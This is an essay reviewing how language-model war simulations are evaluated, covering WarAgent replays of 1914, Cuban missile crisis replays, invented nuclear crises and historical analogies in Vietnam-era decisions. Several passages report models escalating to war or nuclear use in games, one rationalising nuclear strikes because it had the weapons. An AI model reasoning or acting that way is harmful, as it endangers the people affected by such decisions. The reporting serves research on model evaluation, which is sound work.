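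The runs without a trigger also cast doubt on the runs with one. By the fifth round, all eight countries had mobilised, including the United States, although nothing had happened. Europe had thousands of quiet days before 1914 without anything like this. The designers compare the result to a cold war, but general mobilisation was a far graver step in 1914 than it is in WarAgent. In the simulation, mobilising carries no penalty and follows no timetable, so agents can mobilise and then take no further action. The designers acknowledge that they did not model how long each army took to mobilise.

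### Whether war was bound to come

The designers conclude from these runs that a conflict like the First World War "was bound to occur eventually". They reason that tension rises even without a trigger, and that minor triggers are inevitable.

The first problem is that the triggers that led to war were not minor. No two European great powers had fought each other since 1871, so a battle between Austria-Hungary and Russia with hundreds of deaths was far from certain to happen. Naval incidents were more likely. In 1904, Russian warships fired on British trawlers in the North Sea and killed two fishermen, and Britain and Russia settled the matter through an international inquiry.

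Even if such incidents were certain to happen, the conclusion would depend on how often each one leads to war. By the streetcar calculation, if one naval incident in three led to war, four incidents would bring war with a probability of 80 percent. But the interval for that one-in-three rate runs from 1 to 91 percent. At 1 percent, four incidents would bring war only about 4 percent of the time, and at 91 percent war would be practically certain. The calculation also assumes that Europe would stay equally dangerous from one incident to the next, which WarAgent can't test because every run starts from the same profiles.

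The designers' own results also count against inevitability, because a change in the agents' instructions was enough to keep the peace.

### How much the instructions mattered

By default, each agent reads that it is "playing a virtual war game" and should try to make its country win and survive. This gives it a reason to expect a war before it learns anything about Europe. The designers tried two other wordings, with three runs of ten rounds each.

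Under the aggressive wording, agents may take any aggressive action that benefits the country and should carry out necessary declarations of war promptly. Under the cautious wording, they should take care with decisions that have lasting effects, such as declaring war. The cautious wording also omits the default question about whether an action could quickly achieve the country's ambition.

With the aggressive wording, agents declared war in the first round. With the cautious wording, none did in ten rounds. The trigger was apparently still the assassination, so a few sentences of instructions made as much difference as removing it, with war in none of three runs against seven out of seven. The effect of the aggressive wording is less certain, because the designers write that war takes several rounds to begin under the default wording, but it begins in the first round of the run they print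 in full.

Large changes to the countries' strength had much less effect than changes to their history, morale or policy. The designers cut the German army from 0.89 million soldiers to 0.3 million and the navy by a similar proportion, and tripled the French army to 2.7 million. Germany still entered the war in the fourth round on average, about as early as before, and France was no more willing to fight. Cutting Germany's population and economy to a third and tripling France's also had little effect. But when the designers deleted the history of hostility between France and Germany from the profiles, the two countries did not fight each other. When they rewrote either American morale or American policy to be more ambitious, the United States sought alliances with Britain and France in the first round of all three runs.

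GPT-4 therefore responded to statements about what a country wants or resents, but barely to its military strength. This is a serious defect in a replay of 1914, because a simulation in which Germany goes to war just as readily with a third of its army can't test Levy's view that fear of losing a military advantage drove German leaders.

Newer models are also sensitive to the set-up, although the evidence comes from invented crises. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and three other models played an abstract game in which 65 percent of the basic runs ended in war. The share fell to 42.5 percent when the agents could communicate, and rose to 100 percent when they knew that the game would last exactly ten periods. The choice of model mattered as much. GPT-5 went to war in 96 percent of its games across all versions, while an Anthropic Sonnet model never did in the basic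 version. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which used a fictional nuclear crisis modelled on the early Cold War, adding a deadline raised GPT-5.2's median score on the study's escalation scale from 175 to 900. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a border dispute between two invented nuclear powers with AI players, and concludes that the source of AI escalation is not yet known.

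### Replays of the Cuban missile crisis

Much of the research since WarAgent has moved away from historical conflicts. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for instance, cites WarAgent as the historical approach and studies possible future conflicts instead. Two later projects, however, replayed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From Script to Stage*, used GPT-4o to write a script for the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis and GPT-5 mini to review it. Agents for the United States and the Soviet Union then acted it out. The simulation ended peacefully but with tense relations, as the real crisis did. However, a supervising agent injects a "correction event" if a run departs from the storyline, and the researchers also kept revising their request based on the results, so the peaceful ending was close to being scripted.

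When Guo and colleagues instructed the agent playing Kennedy to be consistently hardline, small clashes broke out on 23 and 24 October, and the crisis ended in a limited conflict. This is another result of changed instructions, and Guo and colleagues describe only one final outcome for each version, so their results can't be used to estimate how often either version would end in war. Their measure of accuracy doesn't help much either. GPT-5 mini rated the similarity between the agents' decisions and the real ones at 72.5 out of 100 in the peaceful version and 66.3 in the hardline one, a difference of only six points even though the hardline version ended in shooting.

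Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, treated the crisis as a game tree with up to four moves. At each point, an agent playing one side proposed one to three actions. Another agent scored every possible ending for each side, and the program worked backwards from those scores to find the best move at every step. In 56 of 60 runs, the resulting path was de-escalation.

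The runs reached the historical ending, but the moves along the way were much less accurate. GPT-5 sorted the moves into four types (escalating, signalling, de-escalating and waiting) and compared them with a reference sequence based on Zagare's work on the missile crisis. In the 43 runs with four moves, the first three matched the reference 54, 44 and 35 percent of the time, and the last matched every time. Random guessing among the four types would match 25 percent of the time.

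That could mean that peace was likely whichever route the leaders took. It could also result from the values the evaluating agent gave to nuclear war and a settlement, or from recall of how the crisis ended. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, makes a related objection to open-ended war games run by language models, in which the models generate both what the players attempt and what happens next. He argues that such games are suitable for finding faults in AI systems that influence decisions, but nobody should base policy on them without an auditable case that they are safe.

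Another difficulty is that the same replay may come out differently each time. In *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado (2026) criticise WarAgent and similar systems for this and for their models' tendency to agree with one another. The paper's own simulation, of a quarrel between a warrior and a blacksmith in Iron Age Spain, repeats exactly because the model always chooses the most probable next word and the software and hardware are fixed. Other researchers can therefore check a run, but the method produces only one outcome. Anyone estimating the probability of war still has to vary something between runs, and the estimate will depend on what they vary.

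WarAgent's default runs always ended in war, even though language models' tendency to agree should make simulated crises too peaceful. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), six models in four crisis scenarios at first made choices similar to human players', but later diverged from them.

WarAgent's three replays all cover periods that led to war, and both Cuban replays cover a crisis that did not. A program that always produced the same outcome, whether war or peace, would do well on one of these two sets. The Balkan crisis of 1912–13 would be a harder test for WarAgent, because most of the profiles could stay the same and the great powers kept the peace.

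## How a simulated war can be tested

A simulation of July 1914 that ends in a general war matches history, but the match is weak evidence that the simulation is sound. A sound simulation would lead to war about as often as the real situation would have if Europe could have gone through July 1914 many times. The match supports soundness only if war is more likely in a sound simulation than under the alternative explanations. Two obvious alternatives are that the players or the model may be reproducing the known outcome, or that the simulation may end in war wherever it starts.

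Every run ends in war under either alternative, but a sound simulation will sometimes end in peace unless war was certain in 1914. WarAgent ran its default replay seven times with each model, so the table also gives the chance of seven wars in seven runs.

| If the simulation… | War in one run | War in all seven |
|---|---|---|
| is sound, and the real chance of war was 50 percent | 50 percent | 0.8 percent |
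| is sound, and the real chance of war was 90 percent | 90 percent | 48 percent |
| recalls the outcome | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| always ends in war | 100 percent | 100 percent |

Seven wars in seven runs therefore make it less likely that the simulation is sound. Suppose each of the three explanations starts with a probability of 33 percent. The seven wars cut the probability that the simulation is sound to 19 percent if the real chance of war was 90 percent, and to less than 1 percent if it was 50 percent.

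Matching the details of a war is better evidence than matching only its outcome, but it only helps rule out the possibility that the model turns every situation into a war. Such a model would be unlikely to put the right countries on each side. GPT-3.5 usually got the sides wrong, while GPT-4 did much better, so GPT-4 was probably doing more than always predicting war. But a model that recalls the outcome will also recall who fought whom, so accurate details can't separate reasoning from recall.

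### Adding the crises that ended in peace

An organiser can detect a simulation that always ends in war by running it on crises that did not lead to one. The great powers went through four serious crises from 1905 to 1913 without fighting each other, then went to war in 1914. Because the Balkan states did fight in 1912–13, the forecast should cover only war among the great powers. The organiser runs the simulation many times on each crisis, uses the share of runs that end in such a war as the forecast, and calculates the Brier score.

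A simulator whose runs always end in war has squared errors of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so its score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. A simulator whose runs end in war 20 percent of the time, whatever the crisis, has a squared error of 0.04 four times and 0.64 once, so its score is 0.8 ÷ 5 = 0.16.

| Simulator | Forecast for each of the first four crises | Forecast for 1914 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ends in war | 100 percent | 100 percent | 0.80 |
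| Even odds every time | 50 percent | 50 percent | 0.25 |
| Always ends in peace | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 20 percent every time | 20 percent | 20 percent | 0.16 |
| Sees more danger in 1914 | 10 percent | 60 percent | 0.04 |
| Recalls every outcome | 0 | 100 percent | 0 |

The score to beat is 0.16, which a forecaster would get by knowing that one of the five crises ended in war but not which one. This benchmark has a slight advantage, because nobody in 1905 could have known how many of the crises would end in war. Beating it is still not much of an achievement with so few cases, since someone who picked one crisis at random as the dangerous one would choose 1914 one time in five.

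The number of runs matters too. If a simulator's true rate of war is 20 percent, a set of seven runs will contain no wars about one time in five. With 100 runs, the estimate will usually fall within 8 percentage points of the true rate.

Adding peaceful crises to the test exposes a simulator whose simulations always end in war, but one that only reproduces the history of Europe gets a perfect score, as the last row of the table shows.

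### WarAgent's two checks for recall

*War and Peace (WarAgent)* reports two checks on whether the models were remembering 1914 despite the disguised names. In one, GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, which means that its training was continued on new examples. The 108 examples described a world in which Austria-Hungary did not declare war after the assassination and the First World War never happened. One example asked whether Serbia had accepted the ultimatum. The paper's reasoning was that a model relying on memory would now reach peace in at least some runs. Seven more runs of the replay still led to a global war.

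This result is hard to interpret. The examples were about Franz Ferdinand and Austria-Hungary, but in the disguised replay the victim is the king of Country A, so the model may not have connected the two. The designers also ran the test on GPT-3.5, the model least likely to be recalling the real war. Its wars made little sense even before the fine-tuning, and included one between Britain and France. GPT-4's wars resembled the real one, but the designers did not fine-tune GPT-4. If the test does show that GPT-3.5 was not relying on recall, it also strengthens the suspicion that the set-up produces war whatever the model has learned about 1914.

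For the other check, the designers restored the real names and told the agents to replicate the historical record. After two rounds, all three models scored 97 out of 100 on alliances and 100 on mobilisation, but only 13 to 19 on declarations of war, because they declared almost all the wars of 1914–18 at once. These runs were also very similar across models, whereas the disguised runs varied a lot and included treaties that never existed. The designers conclude that the disguise worked.

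But they changed two things at once:

| | Usual instructions | Told to replicate history |
|---|---|---|
| **Disguised names** | The default replay | No runs reported |
| **Real names** | No runs reported | The second check |

The difference between the two sets of runs could come from the names, the instruction or both. Runs with real names and the usual instructions would have shown the effect of the disguise. The check does show that all three models had learned the history well and that the default runs were not direct copies of it. A model could still partly recognise the crisis and lean towards war without copying the details.

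A more direct test is to ask participants which event the disguised text describes, as Hermann and Hermann did with their players. An organiser can show a model the text and ask the same question. If it answers "July 1914", the disguise has failed.

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found an extreme case of recall in their own Napoleonic war games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. They suggest starting with the exact historical record and changing it step by step to find the point at which a model stops repeating the record and starts responding to the situation.

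### Telling a model to forget

Another approach is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They told nine models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023 to answer 477 questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 were resolved before the training data of any model ended, so the models had probably read the answers. The other 276 were resolved after all the training data ended. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups.

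The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap in Brier scores. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91 percent, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33 percent. Li and colleagues think the reason is that major political events get so much coverage that models learn them more deeply. If so, knowledge of the outbreak of the First World War must be among the hardest to suppress.

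The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither model could have read about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

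Reading a model's explanations does not solve the problem either. In models trained to reason at length, 98.8 percent of explanations contained nothing from after the cut-off date, yet these models had a larger gap than the others (0.086 against 0.064 when they answered directly). So even if the agent for Germany gives sensible 1914 reasons for its choices, the outcome of the replay may still depend on the model's knowledge of what happened. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure that splits an explanation into single claims, dates each one, and lets only claims from before the cut-off into the forecast. That should remove open use of hindsight, but it is less clear that it can remove a leaning towards the right answer that never appears as a claim.

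The choice of question can also reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Journalists write less about it afterwards, so researchers who draw test questions from later news will seldom ask about it. A question about a company's results therefore hints that the company survived. Simulations of famous crises have the same flaw. People simulate July 1914 because a world war followed, and a model that reads about a murdered king, eight armed countries and a "virtual war game" can guess that the scenario leads to war, even if it doesn't recognize which war. The best protection is to choose crises by a rule that ignores how they ended, such as taking every great-power crisis in a given period.

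### Models that have read nothing after 1913

A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the crisis. Ranke-4B, a family of models by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth (*History LLMs*), has four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 80 billion tokens, or pieces of words. According to daily.dev, there are versions that stop at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The 1913 version could play the governments of July 1914 without having been trained on accounts of what came next. The 1939 version would suit the Polish crisis only if its text ends before September.

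The main weakness of such models is their limited knowledge. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, then tested it on 1,744 historical events that a modern model could identify. For events before its cut-off, the better of its two instruction-trained versions gave the right year and some other correct information only 6.2 percent of the time. When the year was ignored, its score rose to 20.3 percent. A model that can't give much information about the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 is poorly equipped to represent Austria-Hungary in a simulation of 1914.

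A small amount of later knowledge also got in. The same version correctly described, with the year, 0.1 percent of events after 1913, or 0.6 percent on the looser standard. Luo and colleagues traced leaks about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to library records that date a whole series by its first volume. They also point out that leakage is hard to measure in a weak model, because a model that can't reproduce something from its training data will appear not to have been trained on it.

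The text also has a national slant. About 98 percent of TypewriterLM's training data comes from books in Harvard's library, mostly American publications, so the model would learn about Vienna and Belgrade mostly from distant sources. Collections in other languages would help. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish, written when Poland was divided between Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary, and trained models on them. But that collection runs up to 1918, so a replay of July 1914 would have to leave out the last four years.

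Larger models hold more knowledge. Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text up to 1930, recalled 34.5 percent of earlier events on Luo and colleagues' strict standard. It also correctly named the American president of 1936, which should have been impossible with that training text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured how improbable descriptions of events from different years were under the model. The improbability rose after the cut-off, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, as it should in a model without information about the future. The researchers are still developing tests of how well it forecasts.

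The Decoder reports that Talkie, when asked about another world war, called one unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but also warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe. One answer can't show how accurate the model is, and many sensible people in 1930 also thought another war unlikely. The answer does suggest that the model was not recalling the events of 1939, whereas GPT-4 may have been recalling the events of 1914 when it simulated them.

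Luo and colleagues propose testing how such models react to "future" events, but neither they nor Talkie's makers have replayed a crisis with them. For more recent wars, *Wieszcz-XIX* lists two families of modern models with yearly cut-offs, ChronoGPT (1999 to 2024) and TiMaGPT (2011 to 2022). The models with cut-offs before Russia's invasion of Ukraine could in principle be tested on it without knowing about it, although the TiMaGPT models are very small.

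### Escalation in invented crises

An invented crisis has no real outcome, so a model cannot recall it and nobody can score the model's prediction for accuracy. Simulating one can still show whether the model tends to choose war regardless of the situation, which, like recall, could explain a perfect record on 1914.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, provided the best-known early result. Eight invented nations, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. On each day, a nation could take up to three of 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and send messages. Another model summarised the consequences. The researchers ran five models ten times in each of three scenarios, one with no opening incident, one that followed an invasion and one that followed a cyberattack.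 These are the results without an incident, as shares of all actions:

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03 percent | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00 percent | 0.21 percent |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58 percent | 0.20 percent |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65 percent | 7.08 percent |

GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not yet trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, used nuclear weapons about 20 times per run. In one case, the reason it generated was that it had the weapons, so it should use them. The same situation therefore led to anything from no violence to nuclear war, depending on how a company had trained the model. All five models built up their armed forces in every scenario.

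Rivera and colleagues warn that their prompts probably influenced the results. The scenario without an incident was not entirely neutral, because the descriptions gave some nations the aim of changing the world order and others the aim of preserving it. The researchers also did not tell the models they were in a simulation.

The models in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* are much newer and far more violent. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which did not have to match their action.

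In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In 76 percent of games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of a rule that sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

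The rules of the game rewarded this behaviour. After each turn, the side that had taken the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Both sides lost forces in the fighting, but the less aggressive side also lost territory. The models had access to the territorial balance and often cited it when explaining their choices. Payne also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures.

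The games would have been a very poor forecast of the real Cold War. Their two powers resemble the United States and the Soviet Union between 1958 and 1962, when neither used a nuclear weapon against the other. A forecaster who gave a 95 percent chance of nuclear use in the Cuban missile crisis would have had a Brier score of 0.90 on that question. Payne does not offer the games as forecasts, and says that such simulations are useful only after careful comparison with how people reason. He also raises the possibility that luck prevented nuclear use in the real Cold War, and that real leaders under enough pressure might use nuclear weapons too.

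League and Dawson expected to see the same escalation in their own game, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They tried three versions, with a few runs of each:

1. The players set their own goals. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but found ways to avoid war.
2. One side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players avoided war again, this time without the demonstrations.
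3. Red received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. The game ended in nuclear use.

League and Dawson suggest that the objectives written into a game, rather than the models' own dispositions, may cause the escalation. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have blamed the training text, which contains far more writing about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis down. The new game cannot show whether League and Dawson are right, because it differed from Payne's in at least two ways. It had different objectives, and the players wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a list. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered. They estimate that a few hundred runs with a single model and scenario, varying both features, would be enough to find out.

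Historical replays have the same weakness, since cautious instructions were enough to prevent war in every WarAgent run. More runs will not remove this bias, just as they would not with human players. To detect it, the organiser must compare the simulation with something outside it. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models play out a dispute over Greenland, uses the International Crisis Behavior data for this. It sorts the models' actions into the data's categories and compares them with what states did in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015.

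### Models and people in the same game

Simulated games can also be compared with games played by people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same game to 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The game is set in 2026, when Chinese militia boats surround an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. Each team first recommended when American forces should open fire and whether to use a new AI-controlled weapon. It then learned that the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and chose a response. The two moves offered 21 possible actions. For each version of the experiment, one model simulated 80 games by writing a whole team's discussion.

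GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on eight. "About as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant. With only 21 human teams, a model could differ noticeably from the experts and still meet this standard. For example, if half of the teams choose an action, the margin of error on that figure is about 21 percentage points.

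The ranking of the two models also depends on the measure. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on more individual actions, but GPT-4 was closer to them in how the second move related to the first. After a cautious first move, 67 percent of human teams acted aggressively in the second, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and 85 percent for GPT-3.5.

The most damaging result for historical replays comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who found that neither model's choices changed significantly when they described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with one another, even when instructed to. A simulator whose choices barely depend on the players' personalities can't show how the loss of Franz Ferdinand's advice affected decisions in Vienna.

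Newer models may play a character better than these 2023 models, but in *AI Arms and Influence* each model kept its own style whether it was playing the cautious leader or the erratic one. Payne concludes that the models' tendencies outweighed the historical profiles.

Agreement with people tests a model's forecasts only indirectly. The experts were playing a game, and nobody knows what a real president would do in the same situation. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* found that models start out similar to people and then diverge, but the people it studied were students on a business course. A model could imitate either group perfectly and still forecast badly. It would then have the same weaknesses as human role-play, which has almost no record of forecasting wars.

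### What an adequate test would need

A test that could tell a sound simulation from a biased or remembering one would need five things:

- **Crises that ended in peace as well as in war**, chosen by a rule that ignores the outcome.
- **Many runs of each crisis**, probably 100 or more, so that the share ending in war is a usable forecast.
- **Several wordings of the instructions**, with the results for each. If the forecast moves from 10 to 90 percent when one sentence changes, the simulation has no forecast to offer.
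- **Outcomes that the simulator can't know**, because its training text ends before the crisis.
- **Forecasts on record before the outcome**, with the benchmark they have to beat.

Nobody appears to have done all of this for wars. Existing studies each cover part of it:

| Study | Crises | Runs | Varied wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WarAgent | Three, all of which led to war | 7 by default, 3 for most changes | Yes | Disguised |
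| Jansen and Pehlke | One, which ended in peace | 60 | No | Known |
| Guo and colleagues | One, which ended in peace | One ending reported for each version | Yes | Known |
| Rivera and colleagues | Three invented | 10 per model and scenario | Yes | None exists |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Seven invented | 21 in total | No, but some scenarios had deadlines | None exists |

None of these studies recorded forecasts of real crises in advance. Researchers do test language models on questions about the future, but they ask the model for a probability instead of running a simulated crisis.

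Testing a simulator on new crises would take decades. Suppose it can sort crises into a riskier third, of which 35 percent become wars, and a safer two-thirds, of which 8 percent do. Overall, 17 percent become wars, the rate Rao found for crises since 1945. The simulator would have a Brier score of about 0.125, against 0.141 for someone who always forecast 17 percent. The test would need roughly 350 crises to have an 80 percent chance of showing that this difference is more than luck. The International Crisis Behavior project records about five a year, so collecting 350 new ones would take about 70 years.

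An organiser can speed this up by also forecasting smaller steps, such as whether a state will mobilise, accept mediation or fire the first shot. That gives several outcomes per crisis, though they are not independent of one another. The other way is to test models on old crises that happened after their training text was written. A capable model with a 1913 cut-off could be tested on July 1914, and one with a 1929 cut-off on every crisis of the 1930s. Existing models of this kind are probably too weak, and each would have to be run on quiet crises as well as famous ones.

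## How leaders reason from past wars, and whether it helps them predict

Officials in a crisis seldom have a tested simulation, but they remember other crises. Ashton Carter, an American defence secretary under President Obama, called historical reasoning "the dominant mental methodology of real policymakers".

Debates about leaders' use of historical analogies often treat three questions as one. Researchers use archives and experiments to study whether analogies change leaders' decisions, and surveys to study whether they persuade the public. Far fewer scholars have tried to find out whether analogies lead to correct forecasts, which requires listing the predictions and checking them against what happened. The answers can differ, since a president may sincerely rely on an analogy that fails to persuade voters and turns out to be wrong.

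### From a remembered war to a forecast

Reasoning by analogy can go wrong at any of the three stages described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science: retrieving a source case from memory, matching it to the target case, and evaluating the conclusions that follow.

People tend to recall cases that look like the present one, even when a case with the same causes and effects would be more useful. In a 2015 experiment, Trench and Minervino gave people situations with the same underlying structure as the plots of films the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them for a persuasive comparison. Seventy percent used the film when the situation also looked like it, compared with 30 percent when it did not.

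Political leaders draw on a narrow range of past cases. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in 1976 that they favour events they lived through, events that marked their generation, and the last war their country fought. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, adds widely known events, such as the Munich Agreement. The historian Ernest May concluded in 1973 that policymakers usually adopt the first comparison that comes to mind without checking whether it fits. Surface likeness can be useful, because things that look alike often work alike. Experts get better at spotting deeper similarities, but few leaders get much practice with wars between states.

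When people match a current crisis to a past war, they can build a comparison that is consistent but still arbitrary. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, studied how Americans matched the Gulf crisis of 1991 to the Second World War. Those who saw President Bush as Roosevelt tended to see the United States as the United States of the 1940s, while those who saw him as Churchill tended to see it as Britain. Both sets of roles are consistent, but they suggest different expectations about who will fight and when.

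The last stage fails when whatever caused the outcome in the source case is missing from the target case. Someone who knows only that two crises look alike cannot detect this, because doing so requires a view about what caused the earlier outcome.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in 1965

The most detailed study of leaders using analogies concerns the American decision to fight in Vietnam. In early 1965 South Vietnam was losing to communist insurgents backed by the North, and President Johnson had to decide how much force to use. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used interviews and declassified documents to trace how three past cases entered the debate: the Korean War; Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938; and Dien Bien Phu, the fortified base in Vietnam where a French garrison surrendered to communist forces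 in 1954.

Khong holds that an analogy helps leaders with six diagnostic tasks. It helps them to define the situation, judge the stakes and find a policy, and then to assess that policy's chance of success, its morality and its dangers. For Vietnam, the three cases gave these answers:

| Task | Korea | Munich | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | A communist North is attacking the South | An aggressor is testing the West | A foreign army is fighting a war of independence |
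| Stakes | The spread of communism in Asia | A world war later | Smaller than the other two cases imply |
| Policy | Send American troops | Do not give way | Stay out, or leave |
| Chance of success | Good, since South Korea survived | Good if action comes early | Poor |
| Morality | Right, as help for a victim | Right, since appeasement was shameful | Doubtful, as it resembles colonial rule |
| Dangers | China may enter the war | Greater if the West does nothing | Support at home will collapse |

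Korea and Munich both favoured fighting, but Korea also brought a warning. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces drove deep into North Korea towards the Chinese border, and China sent in hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Khong uses that warning to explain something that other accounts of Vietnam leave open, which is why Johnson chose the middle course both in the air and on the ground:

| | Milder options | Chosen | Harsher options |
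|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Occasional reprisal raids | Bombing that increases step by step | Heavy, continuous bombing |
| Ground | Withdraw, or carry on as before | Send about 100,000 more troops | All-out strikes by strategic bombers, or calling up the reserves |

The policy of containment, which aimed to stop communism from spreading, explains why Johnson rejected the milder options but not why he rejected the harsher ones that the military chiefs wanted. Officials who had Korea in mind had reason to reject both, because they expected American troops to be able to save the South and feared that too much force against the North would bring in China.

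Even without remembering Korea, officials had reason to fear China, which bordered North Vietnam and had tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. Johnson also had a domestic reason to avoid calling up the reserves, since a public mobilisation might have endangered his social reforms in Congress. The memory of Korea probably made the fear of China more vivid, but archival evidence can seldom settle whether Johnson would have chosen differently without it.

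### Why the weaker comparison won

George Ball, the under secretary of state, told his colleagues in an October 1964 memorandum that Korea was a bad guide to Vietnam. In Korea, the United States had a United Nations mandate and a stable government to defend, and the war had begun with an open invasion. South Vietnam's governments kept falling, and the enemy had infiltrated slowly. Ball thought the French experience in Indochina was closer.

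American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) supports him on the main difference, arguing that outside communist powers directed the war in Korea, whereas the conflict in Vietnam had local roots. On that view, American officials had understood Korea correctly but were wrong to treat Vietnam as a similar war.

Khong gives two psychological reasons why the Korean analogy persisted. First, Korea and Vietnam looked alike, since both were Asian countries divided between a communist North and a South allied to the United States. Second, once people have adopted a comparison, they notice the evidence that fits it and discount the rest, so pointing out differences does little to change their minds.

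But surface likeness cannot be the whole explanation. Dien Bien Phu had happened in Vietnam itself, against the same enemy, only eleven years before, but it was a French defeat. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, assured Johnson in June 1965 that the comparison did not hold, because France had fought a colonial war and was divided at home. Korea was the Americans' own war, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been in charge of Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when it began. Jervis's point about personal experience fits this better than the point about appearances.

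These comparisons had mixed results as forecasts. Those who reasoned from Korea were right that China would not send its infantry against the Americans if the United States did not invade the North, though China's response to an invasion was never tested. They were wrong that South Vietnam would survive. Those who reasoned from Dien Bien Phu were right that a Western army would fail and that support at home would give way. But the same comparison misled Johnson in early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops surrounded the American base at Khe Sanh. He feared another Dien Bien Phu, but the base held.

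### Whether analogies shape decisions

Sceptics think leaders settle on a policy first and look for a precedent afterwards. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* describes political actors who "reason in reverse" and invoke lessons to sell policies they support for other reasons. Khong replies that a need to persuade the public can't explain why officials repeatedly used analogies in private.

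When leaders use an analogy in private, that is good evidence that they take it seriously, but weaker evidence that the analogy came before their policy preference. Mumford retells the journalist Bob Woodward's account of a National Security Council meeting on 12 September 2001. President George W. Bush wanted to prepare Americans for a long conflict, and was frustrated that his advisers were thinking about the Gulf War when Vietnam suited that purpose better. Even in private, he was choosing a precedent to fit his strategy. His colleagues took different lessons from Vietnam. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, worried about the lack of a coherent plan, while Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, wanted no pauses in the bombing.

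Gavan Duffy, a political scientist, criticised Khong in 2001 for giving too much weight to the reasoning of individuals and too little to structure. On this view, America's Cold War commitments and domestic politics would have pushed almost any administration towards war in Vietnam, whatever its members remembered. Khong's defence is that such pressures explain the decision to intervene but leave open several ways of doing it, and that analogies help to explain the choice among them. The two positions are largely compatible. In 1964, Duffy's factors would have been more useful for forecasting whether the United States would fight, and Khong's for forecasting how it would fight.

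Leaders can turn to analogies even when a crisis has no obvious precedent, as David Patrick Houghton found in a 1996 article on the Iranian hostage crisis. The crisis began in November 1979, when students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought of the *Pueblo*, a navy ship that North Korea had captured in 1968 and whose crew was released after eleven months of negotiation. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought of the Israeli raid at Entebbe in 1976, which had freed most of the hostages there. Vance's precedent was the better guide. The American rescue attempt in April 1980 failed and killed eight servicemen, and the hostages came home through negotiation after 444 days.

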